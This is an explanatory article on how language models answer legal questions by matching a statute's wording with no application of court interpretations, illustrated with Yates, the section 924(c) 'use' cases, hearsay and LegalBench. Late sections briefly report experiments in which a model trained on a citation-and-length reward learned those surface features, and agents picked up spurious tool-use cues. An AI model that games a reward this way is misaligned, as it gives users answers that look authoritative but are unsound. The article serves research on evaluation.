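# Surface-cue shortcuts in legal reasoning by language models

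## What is a surface-cue shortcut, and how does it differ from interpreting a statute?

A surface-cue shortcut in legal reasoning is a way of answering a question from the wording of the facts instead of from the law that governs them. Language models sometimes answer this way. For example, a user describes what somebody did and asks whether a statute (a law passed by a legislature) applies. The description contains a phrase that also appears in the statute, and the model answers yes because the phrases match. The phrase is a surface cue, a feature of the wording that often goes with an answer but does not legally determine it. Such answers are often right, since a statute's words are usually a fair guide to what it covers. They go wrong when courts have given the phrase a narrower or wider meaning than its everyday one, or when the phrase appears in the facts for a reason that has no legal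 weight.

John Yates, a fisherman, for example, threw undersized red grouper overboard to avoid a fine. He was convicted under a federal statute that forbids destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" in an attempt to obstruct a federal investigation. Justice Kagan (2015) pointed out in *Yates v. United States* that nobody in the case disputed that the ordinary meaning of these words covers fish. The US Supreme Court still reversed the conviction. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS limits the "tangible objects" covered by 18 U.S.C. 1519* (2015), the provision now covers only records, documents and similar objects that people use to record or preserve information.

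### Statutes and the courts that read them

A statute usually lists several conditions, all of which must hold before a legal consequence follows. In criminal law each condition is an element, which Harvard (2023), in a vocabulary list for new law students, defines as a basic component of an offense. A word shared by the facts and a statute rarely shows whether every element is met. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), a study of software that predicts which statutes bear on a case, gives an example from the Indian Penal Code. The facts involve forgery, and section 465, on forgery in general, applies. Section 467 also mentions forgery of documents, but it does not apply. It concerns particular kinds of document, such as wills and valuable securities, and the word "forgery" in the facts does not show that one of these was forged.

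A court may have to settle the meaning of even a single element of a statute. *Prompting Beats Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that legislatures must use vague and open-textured terms because they write for whole classes of people and acts. The text does not settle exactly what those terms cover. *Speaking of Language* (2026) defines legal interpretation as determining what a rule in natural language means. In court, this often requires a judge to decide how far a category extends.

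In a common-law system such as that of the United States, the judge's decision then becomes law itself. It is a precedent, meaning a decision that later courts must or may follow. The legal conclusion that binds them is called its holding. A later court takes from the decision only the facts and reasoning that the earlier court needed to reach its result. A lawyer who dislikes a precedent can try to distinguish it, which means arguing that the new facts differ in a way that matters.

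*Stare decisis* is the principle that courts should follow precedent. Lower courts must follow higher ones even when they disagree, and a supreme court ordinarily follows its own past decisions. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kimble et al. v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015), Stephen Kimble had sold his patent on a Spider-Man toy for a lump sum and a 3% royalty with no end date. The patent statute doesn't mention royalties after a patent expires, but the Court had read it in 1964 to forbid them, so Kimble's royalties had to stop. The court of appeals applied the 1964 decision while calling its rationale "arguably unconvincing". The Supreme Court declined to overrule the decision, which would have meant declaring it no longer law. It explained that overruling takes a "special justification" beyond the belief that the earlier judges were wrong, and that overruling a reading of a statute takes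 an even stronger one, because Congress can amend the statute if it dislikes the reading. Until Congress does so, such readings "effectively become part of the statutory scheme", so anyone who applies only the printed text of the patent statute leaves out part of the law.

State courts mostly work the same way. Curtis (2023), in *State Court Structure and Precedent*, counted 48 states whose courts have made rules requiring lower courts to follow higher ones. Kansas is an exception because its intermediate appeals court can treat a state supreme court precedent as overruled before the supreme court has acted.

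Civil-law systems, such as those of France, Germany and Louisiana, rest on comprehensive codes. Earlier cases play a larger part in deciding disputes in common-law systems, as Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) note, and a single decision there can be binding. Civil-law judges more often look for a long series of consistent decisions, which they treat as highly persuasive. A researcher who tests a model on French law therefore needs to compare its answers with the code and a settled line of cases, and one contrary judgment proves little.

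In *Yates*, five justices agreed to narrow the term "tangible object" but disagreed on its definition. The ABA Journal's *Is a fish a 'tangible object'?* describes the split. Justice Ginsburg and three colleagues confined the term to things that record or preserve information, while Justice Alito, who supplied the fifth vote, took it to mean something similar to records or documents. A fish fits neither definition, but lawyers can argue about objects that might fit only one.

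Courts also widen terms, and the law of evidence has an example. The federal rule in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* defines hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Under the companion rule on Indiana University's page, federal courts do not admit hearsay unless a statute or another rule provides an exception.

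Suppose a party wants to prove it was raining, and offers somebody's remark that it was "raining cats and dogs". The remark literally asserts that animals were falling from the sky. Nobody is offering it to prove that, so on a literal reading it is not hearsay and the judge can admit it. Capra writes in *Case Law Divergence from the Federal Rules of Evidence*, a report for the Federal Judicial Center, that most courts have rejected this reading. They treat the remark as hearsay if the speaker meant to communicate the implied point, even though the rule still contains the words "truth of the matter asserted". Capra lists about twenty such departures from the text of the evidence rules. Some of them narrow a rule. For example, one rule bars proof of repairs after an accident, apparently no matter who made them, but courts have admitted evidence of repairs by third parties. His findings call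 for some caution, because he includes a departure if even one federal circuit has made it, and the decisions he cites on implied statements date from the 1980s and 1990s.

### Issue, rule, application, conclusion

American lawyers commonly break the analysis of a legal question into four steps: issue, rule, application and conclusion. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with an imaginary company, BusinessMart, which makes most of its sales in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. The issue is where the company has its "principal place of business", a phrase that helps to decide whether a federal court can hear a lawsuit against it. The rule comes from *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, in which the Supreme Court took the phrase to mean the place where a corporation's high-level officers direct and control its activities. Application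 means picking out the facts that matter under this rule, which here are that the chief executive and the board sit in California. The conclusion is that the principal place of business is California. A reader who had only the phrase, and looked for the place with the most business, would probably say Texas.

A model that takes the shortcut either skips the step of applying the rule to the facts or applies the rule using the everyday meaning of a phrase instead of the court's. It can do this even when it has stated the rule correctly a line earlier.

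LegalBench turns these steps into a benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which researchers can compare models. It has 162 tasks, many of them hand-written by legal professionals, covering six types of reasoning: spotting issues, recalling rules, applying them, reaching conclusions, interpreting legal texts, and understanding legal argument. In a conclusion task, the prompt supplies the rule and the grader checks only the outcome, so a model can get full marks by luck. Application tasks also ask for an explanation. For example, if the question is whether the law on sales of goods governs a contract to sell a bicycle, the explanation must include the inference that a bicycle is a good. The benchmark is limited because each task isolates one type of reasoning, whereas a lawyer takes the same facts through all four steps. Its questions also all have objectively correct answers and come mainly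 from American law.

One of its examples on hearsay shows how little a surface cue may reveal. The dispute is whether Alex is a soccer fan. Alex once told his brother "I like soccer", and that is hearsay, because the party offering it needs it to be true. Alex also told his brother that Real Madrid is the greatest soccer team in the world. Guha and colleagues class this remark as not hearsay, since the claim about Real Madrid need not be true for the remark to suggest that Alex follows soccer. A model that took any quoted remark from outside the courtroom as hearsay would be right about "I like soccer" and wrong about Real Madrid. (A court that counts implied assertions might quarrel with the label, on the ground that Alex meant to convey his enthusiasm. A tester has to fix the governing law before calling any answer wrong.)

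### The shortcut defined

Three things can influence a model's answer to a legal question: the legally relevant facts *F*, the governing law *L*, and the wording *W* in which the question presents them. A sound answer depends on *F* and *L* alone. A model is taking a shortcut if its answers behave in either of these ways:

- The facts and the law stay fixed, only the wording changes from *W* to *W′*, and the answer changes.
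- The facts and their wording stay fixed, the law changes from *L* to *L′* in a way that requires a different answer, and the answer stays the same.

A counterfactual pair is two versions of a question that differ in one element. To vary the wording, a tester might write in one version that Yates "threw the grouper overboard" and in the other that he "disposed of tangible objects, namely the grouper". The event is the same, so a model that finds him guilty only in the version with the statutory phrase is relying on the phrase. To vary the law, the tester can change the date. Before February 2015, according to Kagan, courts uniformly applied the provision to physical things of every sort, including a corpse and a cement mixer. Since *Yates*, the provision no longer covers fish. A model that convicts the fisherman for both dates is not responding to the law.

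Both kinds of pair are easy to get wrong. A change of wording must leave the legally relevant facts alone, which is difficult because replacing "gave" with "sold" changes the transaction, and in a hearsay problem the exact words of a remark may be the fact at issue. A change of law must reverse the outcome. If rewording changes the model's answer, that shows wording affects the answer, but the tester must vary one phrase at a time to learn which words are responsible.

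Most ordinary questions cannot reveal whether a model is using a shortcut. In a core case, the literal phrase and the statute as interpreted give the same answer, so a model can answer correctly by either phrase-matching or legal analysis. A correct answer is evidence that the model has applied the law only in a conflict case, where the literal phrase and the interpreted statute give different answers.

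| Facts | Literal phrase | Law as courts read it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skipper destroys a logbook to obstruct a federal investigation | Tangible object | Covered | Core |
| A skipper throws undersized fish overboard for the same purpose | Tangible object | Not covered | Conflict |
| "It is raining", offered to prove rain | Hearsay | Hearsay | Core |
| "It is raining cats and dogs", offered to prove rain | Not hearsay | Hearsay in most courts | Conflict |

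A document can also contain the language of a legal rule that the court did not apply. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) reports on a supervised ensemble, a group of trained classifiers that vote together, built to detect which article of law a French court had applied without citing it. The researchers examined by hand the 66 cases in which the ensemble wrongly reported an article. In 37 of them, the article's language was present but the court had not applied the article; often a party's claim or a contract clause had used the same vocabulary. In 28 others, the ensemble had found the right area of law but the wrong rule. The legal experts who labelled the data had disagreed on 28 of the 37, so some of these errors are debatable. These classifiers are also simpler than a model that writes out an analysis, though the confusion between a rule's language and its application is the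 same.

### What resembles the shortcut

A surface-cue shortcut differs from an invented citation, where the model names a statute or case that does not exist and a lawyer can discover this by looking it up. In a shortcut, the authority (the statute, precedent or other source said to govern the question) is usually real, and the quotation from it may be accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports both kinds of error in models that took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The models cited non-existent statutes and also applied valid provisions where they were irrelevant. Software that checks whether citations exist would catch only the non-existent statutes.

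Ignorance of a case is harder to distinguish from a shortcut, because both can produce the same wrong answer. A model with no knowledge of *Yates* will read "tangible object" literally, and so would a lawyer who had never heard of the decision. Supplying the case helps separate the two explanations. Retrieval does this by finding relevant documents and adding them to the model's prompt before it answers. If the answer is then correct, the model probably lacked information. If the model still answers that the fisherman is guilty with the controlling decision in the prompt, ignorance of the case no longer explains the error.

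Textualism is a respectable method of reading statutes that also starts from the words. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), textualists hold that a judge should focus primarily on the text, while purposivists prefer the reading that advances the statute's purpose. Focusing on the text requires more than matching phrases. *Textualism's Defining Moment* quotes Frank Easterbrook, a leading textualist, who would have judges look at the statute's structure and understand its words as "a skilled, objectively reasonable user" would.

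Kagan's dissent in *Yates* interprets the statute but reaches the same answer as a phrase match. She concluded that the fish was a tangible object and that the conviction should stand. She began with the ordinary meaning, then tested it against the word "any" before "tangible object", the long list of verbs in the provision, and the similar phrase in a neighbouring statute on witness tampering, which courts had applied to a boat and a stone wall. She also accepted that context sometimes defeats the dictionary definition. Her answer could have changed if those checks had come out the other way, but not if the charge had merely been reworded. A model that sides with her has not necessarily taken a shortcut, since four justices of the Supreme Court took the same view.

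A textualist judge on a lower court must still apply *Yates* and cannot convict the next fisherman based on the dissent. According to *Statutory Interpretation, Administrative Deference, and the Law of Stare Decisis*, the Supreme Court gives its specific readings of statutory provisions an elevated form of deference, but has been less clear about whether methods of interpretation bind in the same way. A judge may therefore use textualism to interpret a statute that no higher court has construed.

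Kagan's opinion also sets out her steps, so a reader can check each one. The nearest equivalent for a model is its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer. If the model jumps from a phrase to a conclusion, the chain of thought may show it, but the written steps may not reflect what produced the answer.

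## What does a flawed reasoning chain look like?

Most of the steps in a flawed chain of thought can be correct. A model may cite the right statute and describe the facts accurately, then go wrong when deciding whether a word in the statute covers those facts. For example, the US Supreme Court has ruled three times on the meaning of "uses a firearm" in a federal gun statute, and a reader who knew only the everyday meaning would struggle to predict all three results.

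### Three cases on using a firearm

Section 924(c) of title 18 of the United States Code adds at least five years in prison for a person who "uses or carries a firearm" during and in relation to a violent crime or a drug trafficking crime. Congress did not define "uses", so the courts had to decide what it means.

John Angus Smith offered an undercover officer his MAC-10, a small automatic gun, in exchange for two ounces of cocaine. He did not fire the gun or threaten anyone with it. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trading a gun for drugs counts as using it. Justice O'Connor, writing for six justices, reasoned that Smith had employed the gun as an item of barter, and that the words "as a weapon" appear nowhere in the statute. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that "uses a firearm" ordinarily means using it as a weapon, and that a witness who had once sold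 his grandfather's rifle could truthfully deny having "used a firearm".

Police stopped Roland Bailey's car and found cocaine in the passenger compartment and a loaded pistol in a bag in the locked trunk. In *Bailey v. United States* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that this evidence did not show he had used the gun. The statute requires "active employment" of the gun, which includes firing it, displaying it, trading it or hitting somebody with it. Mentioning a gun can also count if the offender does so to influence the crime. Storing a gun near drugs or hiding it within reach in case of trouble does not count.

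Michael Watson was on the other side of a trade like Smith's. He gave an undercover agent 24 doses of oxycodone and received a pistol. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Watson v. United States* (2007) that he had not used the pistol. Justice Souter compared him to a boy who trades an apple for a granola bar. The boy uses the apple, but nobody would say he used the granola. Justice Ginsburg thought it made "scant sense" to treat the two sides of one trade differently, and she agreed with the result only because she thought the Court had decided *Smith* wrongly.

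### A constructed chain that fails

The following question and both answers to it are constructed. The facts resemble Bailey's.

> Cole sells cocaine from his car. He uses a loaded pistol to protect his drugs and cash, and he keeps it in a bag in the locked trunk. He has never shown the pistol to a buyer or mentioned it. Under section 924(c), did Cole "use" a firearm during and in relation to a drug trafficking crime?

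A model that matches phrases might reason like this:

1. Section 924(c) punishes a person who uses a firearm during and in relation to a drug trafficking crime.
2. Selling cocaine is a drug trafficking crime.
3. A pistol is a firearm.
4. Cole uses the pistol to protect his drugs and cash, so he uses a firearm. *(The chain fails here.)*
5. The pistol protects the drugs that he is selling, so he uses it during and in relation to the crime.
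6. The answer is yes.

A correct chain starts from the same statute but looks up what "uses" means before applying it:

1. Section 924(c) punishes a person who uses a firearm during and in relation to a drug trafficking crime. Congress did not define "uses", so the Supreme Court's interpretation governs.
2. Under *Bailey*, a person uses a firearm only by actively employing it.
3. Cole's pistol stayed in a locked trunk. He did not fire it, show it, trade it or mention it.
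4. Keeping a gun near drugs for protection is storage, which *Bailey* excludes, even though people commonly call it "using" a gun for protection.
5. The answer is no.

Step 4 of the flawed chain treats "uses" in the description of Cole as if it meant the same thing as "uses" in the statute. O'Connor discussed this double meaning in *Bailey*. A homeowner can say that he uses a gun to protect his house but has never had to use it, meaning that having the gun makes him safer and that he has never needed to fire or brandish it. The statute covers only the second, active meaning. Steps 5 and 6 follow reasonably well from step 4, so a reader who checked only whether each step followed from the previous one would probably miss the mistake.

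The Court chose the narrower meaning for reasons that matching phrases would not reveal. If storing a gun counted as using it, the word "carries" in the same sentence would add almost nothing. A neighbouring provision on confiscating guns refers to firearms "intended to be used" in crimes, so Congress knew how to write a rule about guns kept for later use. Before the Supreme Court decided *Bailey*, a federal appeals court had upheld the conviction because the gun was accessible and close to the drugs. Step 4 was therefore a defensible reading of the statute until December 1995, when the Supreme Court's decision made it an error.

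A small change to the facts would reverse the answer. If Cole told a reluctant buyer about the pistol in the trunk to make him pay, Cole would be using the pistol under *Bailey*, even though it never left the trunk. A model that applies the holding should change its answer when this fact is added.

### Why one case is not enough

A model can also get one or two of these cases right while following a rule the Court rejected. The table compares the three holdings with three simpler rules a model might follow.

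| Rule behind the answer | Trades a gun for drugs (*Smith*) | Keeps a gun in the trunk (*Bailey*) | Takes a gun as payment (*Watson*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Court's holdings | Use | Not use | Not use |
| Any helpful role for the gun is use | Use | Use | Use |
| Only use as a weapon is use | Not use | Not use | Not use |
| Any trade of guns and drugs is use | Use | Not use | Use |

A model that takes "using a gun" to mean shooting or threatening somebody gets *Bailey* and *Watson* right, and only *Smith* exposes the mistake. The rule about trades in the last row is harder to catch. A model could take it from *Smith*, cite that case accurately, and still convict Watson because his case also involved a swap of guns and drugs. Here the surface cue comes from a precedent, and the model has ignored who handed over the gun, a difference in the facts that turned out to matter.

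The question about Cole is limited to "use" because the rest of the statute might well cover him. In 1998 Congress responded to *Bailey* by extending the statute to anyone who possesses a firearm "in furtherance of" a violent or drug trafficking crime. The Court said in *Watson* that the amendment did not change the part about use. A prosecutor could now charge Cole with possession and argue that the pistol furthered his drug sales. The government expected the same charge to work against most dealers who take guns as payment, though the Court did not decide whether it would.

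The word "carries" complicates this further, and in *Bailey* the justices sent the case back so that the lower court could consider it. In a 1998 decision summarized by Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, the Court held 5–4 that a person carries a firearm if he knowingly transports it in a vehicle, even in a locked trunk. So if a tester asked whether Cole violated section 924(c), "yes" would probably be correct, and the flawed chain would get full marks.

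### "Every contract" in restraint of trade

The flawed chain about Cole misreads a verb, but a word as plain as "every" can mislead a model too. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, dates from 1890 and declares illegal "every contract" in restraint of trade among the states. Suppose that a small bakery in Ohio agrees to buy all its flour for a year from one mill in Indiana. A constructed phrase-matching chain would run as follows:

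1. The agreement is a contract.
2. For a year, other mills cannot sell flour to the bakery, so the contract restrains trade between states.
3. The statute forbids every contract that restrains trade, with no exceptions. *(The chain fails here.)*
4. The contract is illegal.

Step 3 resembles the federal government's argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil case* (1911). The government's lawyers contended that courts had no room for judgment and had to apply the statute to everything within its literal words. The Court answered that this reading would destroy the right to make any agreement about interstate commerce. It interpreted the statute to forbid only undue restraints, which courts identify by what became known as the rule of reason. The U.S. Supreme Court (1918) explained, in a case about the Chicago Board of Trade, that every agreement about trade restrains it to some extent.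 The test is whether the restraint merely regulates competition, and perhaps promotes it, or suppresses it.

A correct chain would therefore replace step 3 with questions about how much flour the bakery buys, whether other mills have plenty of other customers, and how the contract is likely to affect competition. If the bakery is one small buyer among many, the contract is probably lawful.

Standard Oil lost even under the rule of reason, because the Court found that the company's combination of oil companies was an unreasonable restraint. Its own case is therefore a core case, and the bakery is a conflict case. *First Decade of the Sherman Act*, a scholarly history, describes how the word "every" troubled human judges too, leaving them unsure whether Congress had gone beyond the older common law, which prohibited only unreasonable restraints. Two of the Court's own railroad cases from the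 1890s contained broad language that seemed to support the literal reading, and the Court had to limit that language in *Standard Oil*.

### Chains that models wrote

Real chains of thought contain similar mistakes. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) collected examples by giving models 175 multiple-choice questions from a textbook on US civil procedure, the rules for conducting lawsuits. Each question came with a passage explaining the relevant rules, precedents and exceptions, so the models did not have to recall the law. The main test covered GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-v2-Instruct. All five are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often current models make the same mistakes.

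One of the published examples concerns domicile. Federal courts can hear some lawsuits between citizens of different states, and a person's state citizenship for this purpose depends on her domicile. Her domicile is the most recent state where she has lived with the intent to remain "indefinitely", which here means that she has no plan to leave at a definite time or after a definite event, not that she intends to stay forever.

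Marla, who grew up in Montana, moves to Denver for a two-year program in hair styling and rents an apartment on a six-month lease. She is not sure she wants to be a stylist. If she likes the program, she will look for work afterwards in Denver or elsewhere in the West, possibly in Montana. If she doesn't, she will leave it and look for work, hopefully in Denver. The correct answer is that she is now domiciled in Colorado, because her stay is open-ended. One of the wrong options is that she is still domiciled in Montana because the program lasts only two years.

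In one chain, the model correctly stated the definition of domicile and summarized Marla's plans. At its fourth step, it inferred from the six-month lease that she did not intend to stay in Colorado indefinitely. The human annotators marked this step as a misinterpretation because the model had ignored the rest of her plans. Two steps later, the model concluded that she failed the test for a Colorado domicile and chose the option about the two-year program.

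A fixed period is a reasonable cue, because people who come for a fixed period often intend to leave. In the passage supplied with the question, an actor called Acari leaves Hawaii for a one-year job in California and plans to go to New York afterwards. He keeps his Hawaii domicile because he has a definite plan to leave California. Marla has no such plan, so a model that looked only for a fixed period would be right about Acari but wrong about her.

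The phrase "arises under" appears in another of the published errors. A company sues its former employee Garces in federal court for libel, a state-law claim. Garces counterclaims under a federal whistleblower statute. The parties' state citizenship does not give the court power over the case, so the court can hear the case only if it "arises under" federal law. According to the precedent in the supplied passage, this depends on the plaintiff's own claim, so the court should dismiss the case.

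The model stated that precedent accurately, correctly classified libel as a state-law claim, and noted that a federal defense would make no difference. It then added that the counterclaim arises under federal law, concluded that the court could hear the whole case, and picked the option containing those words. The annotators diagnosed a mistake about supplemental jurisdiction, a court's power to hear claims related to one already properly before it, but the chain is also consistent with a phrase match.

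### Sorting the errors

To classify such mistakes, Mishra and colleagues divided each chain into premises, which are the intermediate steps, and a conclusion. They distinguished three kinds of error in a premise:

- A misinterpretation misreads, omits or misapplies part of the law, the facts or the answer options. The inference from Marla's lease is an example.
- An irrelevant premise does not help to answer the question. Asked how much money must be at stake before a federal court can hear a dispute between citizens of different states, one model noted that the Constitution sets no minimum. That is true, but the question was about the minimum in the statute.
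- A factual hallucination contradicts the facts in the question or invents new ones.

They classified conclusions by whether the answer was right and how its support was flawed. A model can reach a wrong answer from false premises, as in Marla's case, or from premises that are true but incomplete. One question that showed the second problem asked whether a state court could hear a case against an out-of-state defendant under both the state's statute and the Constitution. The model correctly found that the statute did not allow it, then chose an option that got the constitutional part wrong. It mentioned the constitutional analysis only after answering, and called it beyond the scope of the question. A right answer can also rest on false or incomplete premises. In a rarer error, the model picks the right option but misstates its content.

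Four student annotators applied this scheme to 120 chains, which four of the models (all except GPT-4o) had written for the same 30 questions. In the premises they recorded 115 misinterpretations, 8 factual hallucinations and 8 irrelevant premises. Invented facts were uncommon, at least when the models were given the relevant law. The 115 misinterpretations can't be read as a count of surface-cue shortcuts, because the category also includes forgotten facts, incomplete rules and plain misunderstandings of the law, and the annotators did not record whether a particular phrase had caused the error.

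### Right answers for wrong reasons

Marking a chain by hand took between 30 minutes and an hour. For the full set of 875 chains, Mishra and colleagues used GPT-4o as an automatic evaluator and gave it the textbook's expert answers for comparison. They reported three scores. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Soundness is the share of premises without an error, which they calculated for each chain and then averaged:

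*S* = number of sound premises / total number of premises

Correctness is stricter. A chain scores 1 if all its premises and its conclusion are free of errors, and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Soundness | Accuracy | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v2-Instruct | 62.3% | 37.1% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 49.3% | 45.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.7% | 41.7% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 73.8% | 72.5% | 41.7% |
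| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 73.7% | 44.5% |

GPT-4o answered 73.7% of the questions correctly but produced a fully correct reasoning chain for only 44.5%. By this measure, about two in five of its right answers had at least one error in the reasoning. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share was about seven in ten.

A model can have high soundness and low correctness because one bad step makes a whole chain incorrect. GPT-4o wrote an average of 5.56 premises per chain. If each had an independent 78.4% chance of being sound, only about 26% of its chains would have no false premise (0.784 to the power 5.56). The real share must be at least 44.5%, so the errors were concentrated in some of the chains. Mishra and colleagues also found that much of a typical chain repeats material from the question, and that most errors occur in the smaller part where the model draws a new inference. The constructed chain about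 Cole follows this pattern, with three safe steps before the one that requires legal judgment.

Marla's question also produced a right answer for a wrong reason. Mistral-7B-v2-Instruct chose Colorado, but its explanation was that her intent to stay for the duration of her program could establish a domicile there. Under the rule, a plan to stay only until the program ends would weigh against a Colorado domicile. The model would probably give the wrong answer for a student who did intend to go home after graduating.

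An even clearer example involves removal, which means moving a case from state court to federal court. A company sues Pollux in state court for breach of contract, and he raises federal patent law as a defense. He cannot remove the case, because the company's own claim does not arise under federal law. The model chose the right option, but its reason was that the company had sued in state court. That is true of every case a defendant tries to remove, so the model's reason would rule out removal entirely.

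These examples show that right answers can come with bad reasoning, but the automatic evaluator probably exaggerates how often this happens. For the four models that human annotators also marked, the average gap between accuracy and correctness is about 27 percentage points by the evaluator's scores and about 12 by the annotators'. Of 30 chains from GPT-4-turbo, the annotators found only one that reached the right conclusion from a false premise. The two sets of questions differ in size, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

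The evaluator caught between 84% and 91% of the faulty premises the annotators had found, but it sometimes flagged sound ones too. In one chain about Marla, it marked the statement that her intent was "somewhat ambiguous" as false. Yet Mishra and colleagues themselves describe her plans as ambiguous, and they treat this as a reason for placing her domicile in Colorado.

They conclude from the gap that models often rely on superficial patterns, probably learned in training, rather than reasoning. The scores are consistent with that but don't establish it. A model that must choose among four or five options will sometimes guess correctly, and a mistake in one premise may not affect the answer. A tester also can't tell from the written steps alone whether a particular phrase was responsible, and would need a counterfactual pair to find out.

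Mishra and colleagues found that putting definitions of the common errors into the prompt improved accuracy only slightly. They tested Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with four prompting methods each, and the largest improvement was about 4 percentage points, or seven questions out of 175. Llama improved with all four methods, while Gemini improved with two and got slightly worse with the other two. Even Llama's improvement is uncertain, because its accuracy with ordinary step-by-step prompting and no feedback was 45.1% in the main test and 53.7% in this one, a bigger difference than any gain from the definitions. The comparison measured only accuracy, so we don't know whether the models' reasoning became any sounder.

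## Why do models learn these shortcuts, and why can test scores hide them?

Developers train a model by adjusting it until its answers match a set of examples or earn a high score. The adjustment usually depends on the answer, not the reasons for it, so a model can learn to rely on any feature of the text that predicts the answer. In law, the words of the statute usually predict the answer well.

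### How training produces a shortcut

The theory comes from research on simpler systems. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In one example, an image classifier recognized cows on grass but not on a beach, because most of the cows in its training pictures stood on grass. Another classifier seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays because it had learned to tell hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token visible in the scans, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. It did poorly on scans from new hospitals.

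Geirhos and colleagues reproduced the problem with a small neural network that had to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the other two. At least three rules fit those pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing the network on new pictures with the same layout could not show which rule it had learned, because all three gave the right answer. When the researchers moved the shapes to different positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had been going by position.

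Many AI tests have the same weakness as the pictures with the unchanged layout. Researchers shuffle one collection of examples, train the model on most of it and test it on the rest, so any accidental pattern in the training data also appears in the test.

Legal writing contains such a regularity because lawyers and judges tend to describe facts in a statute's own terms when they think the statute applies. In a model's training data, the statutory phrase is therefore often followed by the conclusion that the statute covers the facts. Most of these texts concern core cases, so training on them does little to make a model learn how courts have interpreted the phrase.

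When two rules fit the examples equally well, a network tends to learn the easier one. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to the "Principle of Least Effort" in linguistics and note that which rule is easier depends on the network's design, training data and training objective. Matching the phrase "tangible object" only requires detecting two words, whereas applying *Yates* requires knowledge of the decision and a judgment about whether the object in the new case is one that people use to record information.

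Training does correct some of these errors. If a phrase matcher is trained on *Yates*, it predicts the wrong result, and training adjusts it. But learning to associate fish with acquittal would remove that error just as well as learning the Court's reasoning, and that association wouldn't help in a case where someone throws a fishing net overboard.

### Evidence from large language models

Geirhos and colleagues wrote mostly about image classifiers. They expected bigger datasets to still contain shortcuts, but large language models train on far more text than the systems they discussed, so applying the theory to these models requires separate evidence.

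*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) reports that language models available at the time often judged one sentence to follow from another because the same word sequences appeared in both, a mistake close to phrase matching. For example, "The clerk beside the judge resigned" contains the words "the judge resigned" but doesn't imply that the judge resigned.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They gave OLMo-2 models of three sizes (1, 7 and 13 billion parameters) extra training on 21,606 examples in which each subject area, such as countries or music genres, always had its own sentence pattern. The models then had to complete pairs such as Paris and France. The instruction-tuned versions got 92–94% right when the question used the familiar pattern for that subject, but only 40–51% when it used a pattern from another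 subject, although the underlying fact was the same. Replacing key words with their opposites left accuracy within the familiar pattern at 90–93%, but filling that pattern with random words reduced it to 13–24%. The largest model depended on the pattern at least as much as the smallest.

Shaib and colleagues built that correlation into the data on purpose. They also looked for similar behavior in models without the extra training, and the results were less uniform. When OLMo-2-7B classified the sentiment of short messages, its accuracy with reworded instructions fell from 85% to 48% if the instructions followed a pattern from another task. GPT-4o's results were similar. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, the corresponding drop was 15 percentage points for OLMo-2-7B and only 3 for Llama-4-Maverick. None of these were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length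 before they answer.

Later stages of training can add shortcuts too. Developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions, to teach models when to use tools such as web search. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents trained on prompts in which an irrelevant cue usually appeared when a particular tool was needed. When the cue appeared but the tool wasn't needed, unnecessary use of the tool rose by up to 39%. The shortcut formed only in agents that had already learned to use the tool reliably, and it was much stronger when the cue's meaning matched the tool. The experiment did not involve law, but a statutory phrase is close in meaning to the conclusion that the statute applies, so by analogy it is the kind of cue a model would pick up easily.

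Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tried an extreme version with legal questions. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and length but ignored whether the answer was right. On 320 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, the average answer grew from 107 words to 193 and contained about ten times as many citations, while accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. Accuracy fell mostly because the model had to put its answer on the last line and now usually reached the length limit first. It completed only about 35 answers, and 66% of those were right, compared with 56% before the training. The experiment shows that the model learned the surface features it was rewarded for, but it is poor evidence that the model's legal reasoning got worse.

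### How a phrase matcher scores 90 percent

Suppose a test has 100 questions, with 90 core cases and 10 conflict cases. A program that only matches phrases, without applying the law, gets every core case right and every conflict case wrong, so it scores 90%.

In general, if a share *c* of the questions are core cases, the overall accuracy *A* is a weighted average:

*A* = *c* × *A*(core) + (1 − *c*) × *A*(conflict)

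The table applies this to three hypothetical models. The last column shows what each would score if half of the questions were conflict cases and its accuracy on each type stayed the same.

| Imaginary model | Core cases right | Conflict cases right | Score | Score if half are conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches phrases | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 50% |
| Matches phrases but has memorized five exceptions | 90 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 95% | 75% |
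| Applies the law, with some mistakes | 80 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 88% | 84% |

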